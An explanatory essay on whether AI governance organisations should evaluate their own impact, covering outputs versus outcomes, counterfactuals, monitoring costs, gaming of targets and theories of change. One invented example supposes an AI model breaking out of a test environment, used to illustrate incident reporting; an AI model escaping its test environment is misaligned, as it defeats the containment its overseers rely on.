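# Whether AI governance organisations should evaluate their own impact, and how it can be done

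## What AI governance organisations do and what counts as impact

AI governance organisations work outside government and AI companies to influence the rules and practices under which companies build and use AI. They publish research, campaign, advise legislators and regulators, and train people who go on to work in government. Philanthropic donors pay for much of this work, and their funding has grown quickly since 2024. Evaluating such an organisation's impact means finding out what difference its work has made, which is harder than listing what it has done. This is partly because people in the field use "impact" to mean anything from a published report to a safer world.

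### The organisations and their funders

GovAI is a research group that began about ten years ago and has its main office in London. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the 2024 figure, and its full-time staff grew from around 30 to 40. Its researchers study questions such as which AI capabilities would make biological attacks more likely, and how governments could measure AI's effect on jobs. GovAI also trains people for governments and companies that lack expertise in the subject, mainly through three-month fellowships.

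ControlAI is an advocacy group with fewer than 15 people. It wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities, so it meets lawmakers and asks for their support. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and that more than 110 UK lawmakers back its campaign.

Training and placement programmes put specialists into policy jobs. The Horizon Fellowship, for example, places experts in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington for up to two years. Horizon pays them base salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000, and the host office directs their work. The fellowship has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's notice to students, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship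 and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress runs a similar scheme for Congress alone, and its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists in the 2026 group.

Few organisations work in only one of these categories. The Institute for Law & AI had 28 staff at the end of 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes legal research, model legislation for legislatures, briefings for legislative staff, and a research fellowship. An evaluator of such an organisation has to assess each activity separately, since a fellowship and a legal memo should produce different results on different timescales.

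A few funders support nearly all of them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. Those sums cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding, with no separate figure for governance. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million in 2025 and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. Many of the bulletin's numbers are guesses from public information, and they also cover all of AI safety, but Coefficient would still be the largest funder even if the estimates were far off. The three institutional funders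 that GovAI names (Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) are also the bulletin's three largest for 2025.

### From a paper to an impact

Suppose a research group publishes a paper proposing that AI developers report serious safety incidents to a regulator within three days. The paper is an *output*, something the organisation produces. A month later, two of the researchers brief the staff of a legislative committee. The briefing is also an output, because the group can deliver it whether or not anybody listens.

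If the committee staff learn how incident reporting works and decide to put it in a bill, that is an *outcome*, meaning a change in what others know, decide or do. The clause in the finished law and the reporting desk that an AI company sets up to comply are further outcomes.

*Impact* comes after all of these, and is the difference the organisation makes to what ultimately matters, here the harm or benefit from AI, compared with what would have happened without the organisation. Suppose the company reports that one of its models broke out of a test environment, the regulator warns other developers, and two of them fix the same weakness before it leads to an accident. The impact is the prevention of that accident, provided nothing else would have prevented it.

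That proviso refers to the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the organisation had not acted. If the committee already had somebody else's draft requiring incident reports within seven days, the paper only shortened the deadline by four days, and its impact is whatever harm those four days avert. If instead the clause had a 60 per cent chance of passing without the paper and an 80 per cent chance with it, the group's expected impact is 20 per cent of the clause's value, even though its proposal became law. The impact could also be negative, if the new duty overwhelmed the regulator with trivial reports or took the place of a stronger one.

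The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group active in Washington, studied the smuggling of AI chips into China. According to IAPS (2025), one US bill, the Chip Security Act, incorporated its research on verifying where chips are, and another, Stop Stealing Our Chips, incorporated its research on a whistleblower programme. Text in a bill is an early outcome. The impact would be the effect of any resulting law on smuggling, and then the effect of reduced smuggling on the risks from AI.

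Evaluators elsewhere draw the line between outputs and outcomes in different places. INTRAC's guide *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) points out that some definitions count only deliverables as outputs, while others include initial changes, such as what people know after a training course. Under the wider definition, the committee staff's new knowledge would be an output. The narrower definition is safer for policy work, because a group that treats knowledge gained as part of the briefing can use the attendance list to report that staff learned something, without asking them what they learned.

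Counterfactuals also get harder to establish further along the chain. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, written for evaluators at development banks, explains that outside factors have more influence on later outcomes. Close to the output, the situation beforehand is nearly the same as the counterfactual, so a simple before-and-after comparison is enough. For example, committee staff who knew nothing about incident reporting the day before the briefing would probably have known nothing the day after without it. The same comparison is not enough for the company's conduct two years later, because its insurers, its rivals and a public scandal may all have pushed it in the same direction by then.

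Published "impact reports" mostly concern the earlier links in the chain. Of the results ControlAI lists, the briefings are outputs, while the lawmakers' support and two House of Lords debates are outcomes. The wording of a report can still imply a counterfactual claim. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group "sparked" the two debates, which implies that they would not have taken place, or not then, without the campaign. That may well be true, but counting the debates cannot establish it.

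### Monitoring, evaluation and who asks for them

*Monitoring* means regularly checking whether planned work and expected outcomes have occurred. For the invented paper, one staff member could use a spreadsheet to track whether it came out on time, how many offices received a briefing, and whether the clause is in the latest text of the bill. *Evaluation* means judging more broadly what the organisation achieved, why, and what it was worth.

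The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, groups evaluations by the question they are meant to answer. A process evaluation of the paper would assess whether the researchers reached the right staff early enough. An impact evaluation would estimate how much of the change in the bill was due to them, and a value-for-money evaluation would assess whether the results justified the salaries. All three rely heavily on monitoring data, so a group that kept no record of whom it briefed and when will struggle to evaluate the work afterwards.

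The *Magenta Book* gives two main reasons to evaluate, learning and accountability, and concedes that balancing them can be difficult. If the research group discovers that the committee had settled the wording of the clause a week before the briefing, the researchers learn to go earlier next time. But in a report to a funder deciding on a renewal, the same fact looks like failure, and the staff have a reason to leave it out. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) presents the new edition as a move from "measuring what happened" towards learning while the work is under way. That appeals to a policy group because a lesson about a committee is most useful while the bill is still open.

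Staff mainly want evaluation to help them learn, because they have to choose the next bill and the next paper to work on. Boards need both learning and accountability, because they set the direction and answer for the money. Funders want accountability from each grantee and also want to learn from their grants as a whole. Funders that make decisions quickly may have more use for evidence that the grantee has already collected. Coefficient Giving, for example, has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

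Officials and the public mostly want to know who is advising the government, who pays, and to what effect. Horizon has faced these questions in the press. Federal law allows a nonprofit to pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or the administration. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and quoted a critic who saw a conflict of interest in the AI industry placing staff where they might write its rules. Horizon responded that the programme does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology. Evidence that a placement programme's fellows had shifted policy would please many funders, but it would also strengthen the critic's case.

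AI governance organisations could be accountable to an even wider group of people. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) adjusted several definitions to include communities that use monitoring and evaluation to hold decision makers to account. AI policy affects more or less everyone, and no obvious body speaks for them, whereas the community affected by a village water project is easy to find.

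"Evaluation" has two other meanings in this field. Researchers evaluate an AI *model* by testing what it can do, for example whether it could help someone produce a pathogen, and GovAI's annual report uses the word in that sense. Governments evaluate a *law* by checking whether it has worked, and some UK regulations contain a clause requiring such a review. Neither measures an organisation's performance. The incident-reporting law might work very well even if the paper contributed nothing to it. Companies might also ignore a clause that the paper supplied word for word, in which case the group would have had a great deal of influence but no impact through that clause.

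### What makes the field unusual

Attribution, or assigning credit for an outcome, is difficult in AI governance partly because an organisation may spend years on a handful of decisions that have no comparison group. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare villages that got nets with villages that did not. An AI governance organisation may instead work on something like the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how model developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. GovAI's director of policy and research served as a vice-chair in the drafting, and LawAI's director advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter. Because the code was drafted only once, nobody can compare it with versions drafted without them.

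The delays are also long. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, the voluntary code followed in July 2025, and the powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began to apply only in the second half of 2026. A funder who had backed work on the Act's text and renewed the grant each year would have made at least two renewal decisions after the law came into force and before any developer could be penalised under those rules. Some outcomes came sooner, such as the decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sign the code. Any effect on the harm AI does would come after all of these.

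Much of the advice is confidential. In 2025 GovAI held a reception in Paris on companies' safety frameworks and co-hosted a London roundtable of 10 to 15 experts on Britain's place in AI diplomacy. Both events were closed and held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Officials and company staff speak more freely on those terms, but outsiders have little evidence of whether a GovAI researcher changed anyone's mind, and participants may not be free to tell them.

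The last peculiarity is that the final goal of many of these groups is to make a catastrophe less likely, and the absence of a catastrophe does not show who, if anyone, prevented it. As an invented example, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent. If governance work halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the work halved the risk as if it did nothing. Observing them would be very weak evidence that the work had an effect.

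Groups with broader aims can observe some of their successes. GovAI also works on better statistics about AI and employment, and it can see whether a government starts collecting them. ControlAI exists to avert extinction, so it can observe its outputs and outcomes but never its success. Its claim to impact has to rest on its theory of change, the stated account of how briefing lawmakers should lead to an international ban on superintelligence and how that ban should lead to human survival.

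## Arguments for and against evaluating one's own impact

To find out whether its work makes a difference, an AI governance organisation has to spend money and staff time that could have gone into the work. The argument for doing so anyway has four premises:

1. The organisation can be wrong about what works.
2. Evidence can reveal the mistake while there is still time to correct it.
3. The organisation would act on that evidence.
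4. The gain from acting on it would exceed the cost of collecting it.

All four conditions have to hold. An organisation gains nothing from collecting unfavourable findings if it ignores them, and evidence that arrives after a law has passed cannot change how the organisation lobbied for that law.

Many organisations have either rejected this argument or not yet acted on it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. A rough guess from 2023 is that, outside global health, perhaps 30 to 70 per cent of the movement's organisations had no explicit theory of change, published no assessment of their impact, or had no staff responsible for assessing it. The guess is based on conversations with about 20 organisations and a quick look at the websites of about ten more, some of which may assess their impact without publishing anything.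 It also covers far more than AI governance. Some of the organisations had tried evaluation and found it too hard for too little benefit. Others planned to do it but had many other tasks, and some may have been so sure of their work that they didn't expect an evaluation to change their minds.

### Being wrong about what works

Charities can be wrong about their own work, and some have done harm while trying to help. *Charities aren't doing enough to determine if they're really making a difference*, an article in The Conversation, gives the example of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which set out in 1935 to prevent delinquency among young boys.

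More systematic evidence comes from the UK Ministry of Justice's Justice Data Lab, which will evaluate any programme that aims to reduce reoffending. It matches participants with similar offenders who did not take part and compares how many in each group reoffend within 12 months. Caroline Fiennes, who directs the consultancy Giving Evidence, reviewed the lab's results for charity-run programmes in *Many (many!) charities are too small to measure their own impact*. The programmes varied enormously in how well they worked, and some had increased reoffending, although the charities running them presumably thought they were helping.

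Nobody has a comparable set of results for AI governance, but an adviser to large donors offers two anecdotes. In the first, an organisation reported as a success that someone it had placed in government had sent a memo on AI safety to the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite. In the second, a grantee's report boasted of 20 policy recommendations, but when questioned, the grantee said that only a fifth of them had led to any action, even in part. Four out of 20 may be a good rate for policy work, but the grantee had not thought to report it.

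Even careful organisations make wrong predictions about their work. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and is known for rigour, began evaluating its own past grants only in 2025. It found that some had done much better than its models predicted and others had done worse.

An organisation's evaluation of itself can find mistakes in how it tried to influence policy, such as briefing the wrong committee or briefing the right one too late, but it cannot show that the policy was worth having, at least until the policy has been in force for some time. For example, people in AI governance disagree about whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad on balance, and a group that campaigns for a slowdown could measure its influence perfectly and still be making the world worse.

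### Finding out in time

Fiennes makes the most developed argument against self-evaluation, which is that many charities' programmes are too small to show whether they work. To separate a programme's effect from chance, an evaluator has to compare enough people, schools or towns. When the Institute for Fiscal Studies tested whether school breakfast clubs help children learn, it needed 106 schools, far more than most breakfast charities work in. Of the 104 charity programmes that the Justice Data Lab had analysed by October 2020, 62 were too small to give a conclusive result, even though the lab had the ministry's data on reoffending and staff who knew how to use it.

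A training programme in AI governance would have the same difficulty. Suppose that 60 per cent of a fellowship's alumni work in the field a year later, and that 50 per cent would have done so without it. An evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

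A fellowship with 80 places a year would take almost five years to produce 385 fellows, and the evaluator would also need 385 comparable people who had not been fellows. A study of one year's intake would probably find no significant difference between the two groups, and a careless reader would conclude that the fellowship has no effect.

A group trying to change a single bill has a sample of one, so it was never going to use this kind of statistics. Fiennes had services such as breakfast clubs in mind, and Giving Evidence's *Charities should do much less evaluation* notes in passing that monitoring and evaluation of advocacy work "rather differently". A group can trace its influence through documents such as drafts of the bill. If a committee's draft contains a definition from the group's report, along with the report's typing error, it is clear where the definition came from without studying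 106 committees. It is harder to tell whether the committee would have found an equally good definition elsewhere, and a bigger sample of bills would not help much with that.

Fiennes proposes that most charities use research and leave others to produce it. If good trials have already shown that breakfast clubs work, a new club can cite them and check that its own results are similar, much as most hospitals give patients drugs that were tested elsewhere. AI governance organisations have much less to cite, because nobody has established good ways of measuring the effects of policy work in this field. For new ideas, Fiennes asks only for some evidence from related work that the plan is not "bonkers". A group planning to brief legislative staff could look for research on how such staff use outside advice. She also points out that a good evaluation benefits everyone who runs a similar programme,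 so it is unfair to make the first organisation pay for it. Several fellowships with a shared funder could take part in one study, which would also give it a larger sample than a single fellowship could provide.

The other difficulty is delay. A funder of malaria control can look at malaria rates where the money went, see which grants did well, and choose better next time. A funder of groups that exist to prevent a catastrophe gets no such feedback in time to adjust its grants.

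The donor adviser answered this objection in 2026. He concedes that measuring the impact of policy work is extremely difficult, but says that monitoring it is routine. A donor can ask an organisation what it plans to do and how likely each result is, then check a year later. In his experience, there are usually signs of influence, such as bills that borrow language from a group's publications, lawmakers who mention their conversations with it, and congressional staff who will often say over the phone how influential it has been. He runs an advisory firm that offers donors this kind of monitoring, so he has a commercial reason to think they need more of it, but anyone can test his claim by calling the staff.

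He is right that such signs arrive early enough to be useful, often within months, but they are better at revealing failure than success. If none of the offices a group briefed remember the briefing, the group can be fairly sure that this route to influence is not working, whatever happens to AI in the next decade. If the offices do remember it and a bill follows, the group has learned only that nothing has gone wrong yet, because the law might still be useless. Organisations will therefore get more from monitoring if they use it mainly to find out what to stop doing, rather than to show that they have succeeded.

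Some people in AI safety argue that if AI will surpass human abilities within a few years, organisations should not spend any of that time measuring their impact. This is a good reason not to delay a programme for a five-year trial, but an organisation can review the records it already has without delaying anything. Short timelines also make it more important to notice misdirected work, since a group with only three years to influence the outcome would lose most of that time if it spent two years on the wrong committee.

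### Acting on bad news

Organisations often evaluate their work for reasons other than learning from it. In a 2012 survey of UK charities and social enterprises, which Giving Evidence quotes, 52 per cent said they measured their impact because funders required it, and only 7 per cent said they did so to improve their services.

A field experiment also suggests that organisations are more willing to be evaluated when they expect good news. Researchers at two American universities wrote to 1,419 microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people, with a genuine offer to evaluate their work rigorously. Half of the letters mentioned a real study that had found microcredit effective, and the other half mentioned a real study, by the same researchers and with a similar design, that had found no effect. The encouraging letters drew twice as many positive replies. An institution that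 wanted to know whether its loans worked had, if anything, more reason to accept after reading the discouraging letter. AI governance groups may be more curious about their own impact than these lenders were, but they too depend on donors who prefer good news.

The same incentive affects which results organisations share. Fiennes admitted to Nonprofit Quarterly that a charity she ran kept quiet about bad results. "When the results were good, we would share them," she said. The research that charities do share is not very reliable either. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation graded several years of research reports from its grantees on a scale more generous than those used in medicine, and 70 per cent fell short of "good". Only four of the 86 studies in one library of evidence on the arts in criminal justice met the minimum standard for a government review.

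NPC, a British organisation that promotes impact measurement, agreed with Fiennes in *Charities & evaluation* (2015) that much evaluation is underfunded, poor and done to impress funders. It still held that charities have a moral and practical obligation to understand their impact. That obligation does not remove the bias in evaluating one's own work, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the evaluation. Fiennes's *Most Charities Shouldn't Evaluate Their Work* argues that skilled, independent people should do it, and only when necessary.

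Two arguments support doing at least some of the evaluation in-house. The first is that staff know details an outsider would miss, such as which of two near-identical briefings the committee chair attended, although an outside evaluator can learn most of these by working closely with staff. The second is that staff are more likely to believe findings they produced themselves, but this is an advantage only if the findings are sound.

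Fiennes's other complaint, that charities lack the skills to evaluate their own impact, applies less to research groups. A charity that shelters victims of domestic violence has no reason to employ a social scientist, but GovAI employs several people who could design an evaluation. A team there published a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work in 2025. These researchers would still be judging their own employer, however, and their skill might even make a flattering result more convincing.

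The bias should be weakest when nobody outside the organisation will see the result. A director deciding whether to keep running a seminar series has little motive to fool herself, but she has a stronger one when she reports on the series to a funder, because a year's budget may depend on it. So the evidence of bias in charities' published reports does not show that private evaluation is equally biased. It does suggest that an organisation should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results, and should include the failures when it reports them.

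Deciding in advance also helps an organisation tell whether it would act on the evidence. According to *How can we make impact measurement more useful?* (Fiennes, 2016), most of the impact data that charities gather neither raises money nor improves their performance. Suppose a research group briefs ten offices and agrees beforehand to stop the briefings and move the researcher to drafting model legislation if fewer than three offices have used the material within six months. The follow-up calls are then worth making, but they would not be if the director would continue the briefings whatever the offices said.

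Funders should also use the reports they request. A donor who asks for a report and renews the grant without reading it has wasted the grantee's time. Renewing a grant after a year of missed targets can be sensible, since difficult work often fails, but the donor should at least consider why they were missed before renewing.

### What it would cost

Suppose an organisation spends 3 per cent of its budget on evaluation. This figure is an assumption, but it is within the range people have discussed. Giving Evidence puts total US spending on evaluation at 2 per cent of the value of grants, while one proposal in effective altruism was for organisations to set aside 5 or 10 per cent of their budgets.

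| Share of budget | Organisation spending $11.9 million | Organisation spending $500,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $238,000 | $10,000 |
| 3% | $357,000 | $15,000 |
| 10% | $1,190,000 | $50,000 |

The larger organisation is the size of GovAI in 2025. GovAI spent $7.1 million on staff that year, about 60 per cent of its total spending, or roughly $180,000 for each of its 40 full-time employees. This estimate is rough because the staff total also covers fellows on three-month placements and the headcount grew during the year. At that rate, $357,000 would pay for two full-time evaluators for a year. They could record which officials received which advice, interview some of those officials, and follow up both the fellows and the applicants who narrowly missed a place. Alternatively, GovAI could employ one evaluator and spend the other half of the money on an outside study. Either way, it could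 fund two fewer posts elsewhere, and its research team had only 17 people.

The smaller organisation's $15,000 would buy about a month of one person's time at the same rate. An outside analyst would cost about the same, based on one estimate of $50,000 for three months' work on assessing grants. In a month, a competent person could telephone the staff of a few dozen offices and write up what they said, or investigate one disputed claim of influence in some detail, but could not run a controlled study of a training programme. A criminal justice charity told Fiennes about a grant that included £5,000 for evaluation, and complained that it could not do decent research for that sum. She advises against trying in such cases, because "a bad answer can be worse than no answer".

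Whether 3 per cent is worth spending depends on how likely the first three premises are to hold together. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some important part of the organisation's work is not effective, a 50 per cent chance that the evaluation would reveal this if so, and a 60 per cent chance that the organisation would then do something about it. The chance that the evaluation leads to an improvement is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. If the improvement would raise the value of all the organisation's work by a proportion x, the evaluation pays for itself within the year when

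0.97 × (1 + 0.15x) > 1,

which requires x to be more than about 21 per cent. Few organisations could expect to get a fifth better in a year because of one evaluation. But if the improvement lasts for four years and the organisation pays for the evaluation only once, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. All the probabilities here are invented. The calculation still suggests that a thorough evaluation every few years, before a decision that will last, is a better buy than a moderately thorough one every year.

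Monitoring costs less, though people disagree about how much less. The donor adviser estimates about half a day a year for a handful of targets, and says that reporting takes less than ten minutes if a plan's results are recorded as "passed" or "didn't pass". A practitioner who has done this work inside an organisation replied that it usually takes more than half a day for a single funder, and far longer when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Ten days would cost about $8,000 at GovAI's rate, which GovAI would hardly notice but which is more than half of the smaller organisation's $15,000. The adviser responds that funders should agree on shared indicators among themselves, since a grantee is in no position to insist. That seems right, and it means that funders are partly responsible for the shortage of staff time.

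In a discussion of AI safety training programmes, a sceptic about measurement argued that the programmes plainly work and that the money for an impact analyst should go to a talented manager. He then suggested that the manager should have a short-term performance metric, collect basic data and listen to participants' feedback. Those are forms of monitoring, so his objection was really to more expensive evaluation.

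### When targets distort the work

Measurement can also make the work worse. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The number of meetings in Congress fairly indicates an advocacy group's reach as long as nobody rewards the group for it. One AI safety grantmaker said he does not publish explicit performance criteria because a group that knew its score depended on meetings could arrange hundreds of poor ones with staffers who had little to do with AI.

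The former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that closed in 2025 for lack of funding, thinks the risk of groups gaming the criteria is a reason to write better ones. If groups might hold too many useless meetings, the funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total score reasonably approximates what it wants. He compares this to food inspections: restaurants know in advance that inspectors will look for clean floors and expired food, and nobody worries that they will sweep their floors only to please the inspector. When he assessed homeless shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and also checked that the beds were clean and large enough, so a shelter that scored well on both was doing its job. He accepts that a one-page checklist could not safely govern a billion-dollar grant, but thinks that with five pages of criteria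 for a million-dollar grant, cheating would rarely be worth the trouble, particularly if the funder can overrule the score. He was not a neutral party, since several funders had just rejected his group without explaining their criteria, but his argument does not depend on that experience.

It works well against padded numbers but less well where quality is hard to see. An inspector can look at a floor, but the value of a meeting may depend on what the staffer does with the information six months later, and the group being scored is usually the only witness. Each extra criterion also adds to the time the evaluation takes.

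A group can also distort its work while reporting its results truthfully. If it will be judged on whether a bill passes, it has a reason to choose a bill that would pass anyway, or to drop a clause on developers' liability that is losing the bill votes, even if that clause was the point of the bill. Asking the group to state how likely it is to meet each target helps, because readers who see a string of targets at 95 per cent can question whether they were worth setting. Tying less money to the score also helps, because staff who use an indicator only to decide what to do next have little reason to game it.

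### Monitoring, evaluating and publishing

Much of the disagreement about self-evaluation comes from treating three possible duties as one. These are to monitor one's work, to evaluate it and to publish the findings, and the objections apply much more strongly to some than to others. When Fiennes tells most charities to stop evaluating, she means research that makes "a serious attempt to establish causation", a phrase that Giving Evidence takes from Michael Kell, chief economist at the National Audit Office. She still expects a breakfast club to record how many children come, what they think of it and how their test scores compare with the results of the trials. She and the donor adviser agree on the everyday duties of a small organisation, although they sound like opponents.

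The case for monitoring applies to nearly every AI governance organisation. Monitoring needs no control group and takes days rather than months, and even a group of five people can use it to find out that nobody is reading its briefings. Evaluation is needed only occasionally, and whether an organisation has a duty to do it depends on its size. The person who made the 2023 guess suggested that organisations with more than about ten staff should do a minimum of evaluation, including an explicit theory of change and some internal assessment of results. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, but much smaller organisations will seldom have both the money to answer a causal question properly and a decision large enough to justify the work.

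A separate objection to publishing evaluations is that claiming credit for influence can destroy it. Suppose a legislator's aide takes a clause from a research group and persuades her boss to put it in a bill. The boss has to defend the clause as his own idea and as good for his voters. If the group's annual report then announces that it wrote the clause, his opponents can accuse him of speaking for lobbyists, and the aide will hesitate to answer the group's next email. Other groups that worked on the bill will also resent the claim, and the group may need their help on the next one. Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, has warned that organisations can lose their most important relationships by making such claims publicly.

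Publishing nothing about impact also has disadvantages. Future Matters interviewed 22 major donors who had taken well-paid jobs in order to give money away, and found that 13 of them, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. These donors might have seen confidential reports if they had asked, but other organisations and the public would have no way to learn from those reports.

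The best reply to the objection is that the harm comes from naming people in public, which an evaluation does not require. The research group can keep the aide's emails on file, show them to its board, and let a funder or an outside reviewer read them in confidence. In its public report, it can describe the clause as one that several groups supported. It can also ask the legislator whether he minds being mentioned, or wait until he has left office. However, a group with no influence can also claim that its best work is secret, and readers of the public report cannot tell the difference, so somebody outside the group should have seen the file.

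The objection also does not justify keeping failures private, because a group takes no credit away from officials by reporting that its bill died in committee or that only two of the 40 offices it briefed replied.

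## Theories of change and how to test them

If a group has briefed 40 offices and only two have replied, that matters a great deal when its plan depended on those offices, but not much when the briefings were a sideline. To judge this, the group needs a written theory of change, which sets out how its activities should lead to its intended impact and what has to be true for each link to hold. Writing one takes a few days, but it is harder to write one that could turn out to be wrong.

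### How to write one

The usual advice, found in TASO's *Theory of Change Briefing* for evaluators in higher education, is to start with the long-term change that a programme should achieve. The UK Government's *UK Aid Connect Theory of Change Guidance* suggests working backwards from there and listing, at each step, the preconditions that are together necessary and sufficient for the next change. A University of Edinburgh (2025) guide adds stakeholder mapping, or identifying the people who matter to the problem and how much power each of them has.

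The hypothetical research group that wants AI developers to report serious incidents within three days could work backwards from its goal of fewer serious accidents. A developer can avert an accident by fixing a weakness it would otherwise have missed, which it may do if the regulator warns it in time. The regulator can only give that warning if another developer has reported the same weakness, and developers will report more reliably if the law requires it. The group's own paper and briefing come last in this chain of reasoning. If the group had started with the paper, it might not have noticed that it also needs a regulator with enough engineers to understand the reports, which a briefing to a committee will not provide.

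The group then names who has to act at each link, what it assumes about them, and what observation would count against the link.

| Link | Who must act | Assumption | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From briefing to clause | Committee staff | They have not yet settled the wording | A draft from before the briefing already has the clause |
| From clause to law | Legislators and the governor | Companies will not lobby successfully against it | The clause drops out in two successive sessions |
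| From law to reports | Developers | They notice incidents and fear the penalty | Whistleblowers reveal incidents that nobody reported |
| From reports to warnings | The regulator | It can tell serious reports from trivial ones | Serious reports wait unread for months |
| From warnings to fixes | Other developers | They share the weakness and can fix it | A developer that received a warning has the same accident |

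The group's claim that its conditions are necessary and sufficient can be wrong in two ways. If the clause appears in the bill even though no committee staff read the paper, the paper was not necessary. If developers receive good warnings and still don't fix the weakness, the listed conditions were not sufficient, and the group has overlooked something, such as the losses from delaying a product. TASO also asks authors to list other mechanisms that could produce the same outcome. In this example, insurers might demand incident reports whether or not the law does.

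Nobody can test every assumption at once. The UK Government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* gives priority to the assumptions that are most uncertain or risky. Suppose the group thinks the five links in the table have chances of 50, 40, 80, 50 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the links before it have held. The chance that the whole chain works is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.048,

or about 5 per cent. That may be quite acceptable if the accident would be terrible. But the group can investigate the regulator's link now, years before any law exists, by asking how many engineers the regulator employs. If the answer is none, the chance of useful warnings might fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and the chance for the whole chain would fall to about 1 per cent. The group would then do better to spend the next month on a clause that funds the regulator.

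To be a good test of a link in a theory of change, an observation must be much less likely when the link fails than when it holds. Committee staff send a thank-you email to nearly everyone who briefs them. If they send one 95 per cent of the time when they plan to use the material and 90 per cent of the time when they don't, the email is almost worthless as evidence of their plans. But suppose a staff member rings to ask how a three-day deadline would work over a holiday weekend. If 40 per cent of staff who plan to use the material ask something like this, and only 4 per cent of the others do, the call is ten times as likely when the staff member plans to use the material.

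### Research, advocacy and training

AI governance organisations mostly try to influence decisions through research, advocacy, or training and placement, and each route depends on different assumptions. Research is useful when a decision-maker lacks information or a workable proposal. Advocacy is useful when the proposal exists but too few people with power support it. Training and placement are useful when nobody in the institution could recognise a good proposal.

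Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, based its model of the research route on an episode from the end of the Cold War. According to its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, two foundations funded a study of what might happen to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as it broke up. In November 1991 Ash Carter, who co-wrote the study, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that it had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. The resulting programme helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

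Few chains from research to benefit are as short or as well documented as this one. Even so, Carter says, in an account Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The study may have improved the programme and sped it up without being the reason it exists.

For advocacy, the weakest assumption is usually that people who express support will act on it when acting takes effort or carries political risk. A lawmaker loses little by signing a statement about superintelligence. If the lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement later voted against a binding rule, or would not spend an hour amending one, that would be strong evidence against the campaign's theory of change, however many signatures it had collected.

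Training takes the longest to have an effect, because a fellow has to stay in government, reach a post close to an important decision, and then act differently from whoever would otherwise have held that post. Counting how many alumni work in policy tests only the first of these steps. It would count against the theory if alumni advising on a major AI decision gave the same advice as everybody else.

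The routes also depend on each other, because advocates need proposals to argue for and researchers need someone to take those proposals to legislators. The former head of the Center for AI Policy estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers, because many good proposals had nobody to turn them into bill text. If he is right, many research groups' theories of change fail at the step where advocates take up their proposals, and writing better papers would not fix this.

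### Dafoe's theory of impact

In *AI Governance* (2020), GovAI founder Allan Dafoe set out one of the field's most detailed theories of change for research. In his account, research first produces *assets*, which later help someone, such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state, make an important decision well. These assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, as well as trusted advisers and the credibility and connections that get them heard.

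Dafoe contrasts two views of what makes AI governance research valuable. On the *product model*, the value lies in written answers to specific questions, much as the value of vaccine research lies in the vaccine. On the *field-building model*, most of the value comes from the experts whom the work trains, tests and makes credible. Dafoe favours the field-building model and estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value comes from something other than the written product. He adds that the best way to build the field may still be to concentrate on writing good papers, just as governments award science grants on the merits of the research but justify them by the expertise they create.

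If the estimate is roughly right, an evaluator who only checks which bills borrowed from which papers will miss most of what a research group achieves. But Dafoe offers no data for it, and a group whose papers go unread can always claim that its value lies in the other 80 per cent. That claim is acceptable only if somebody also tests for the other assets.

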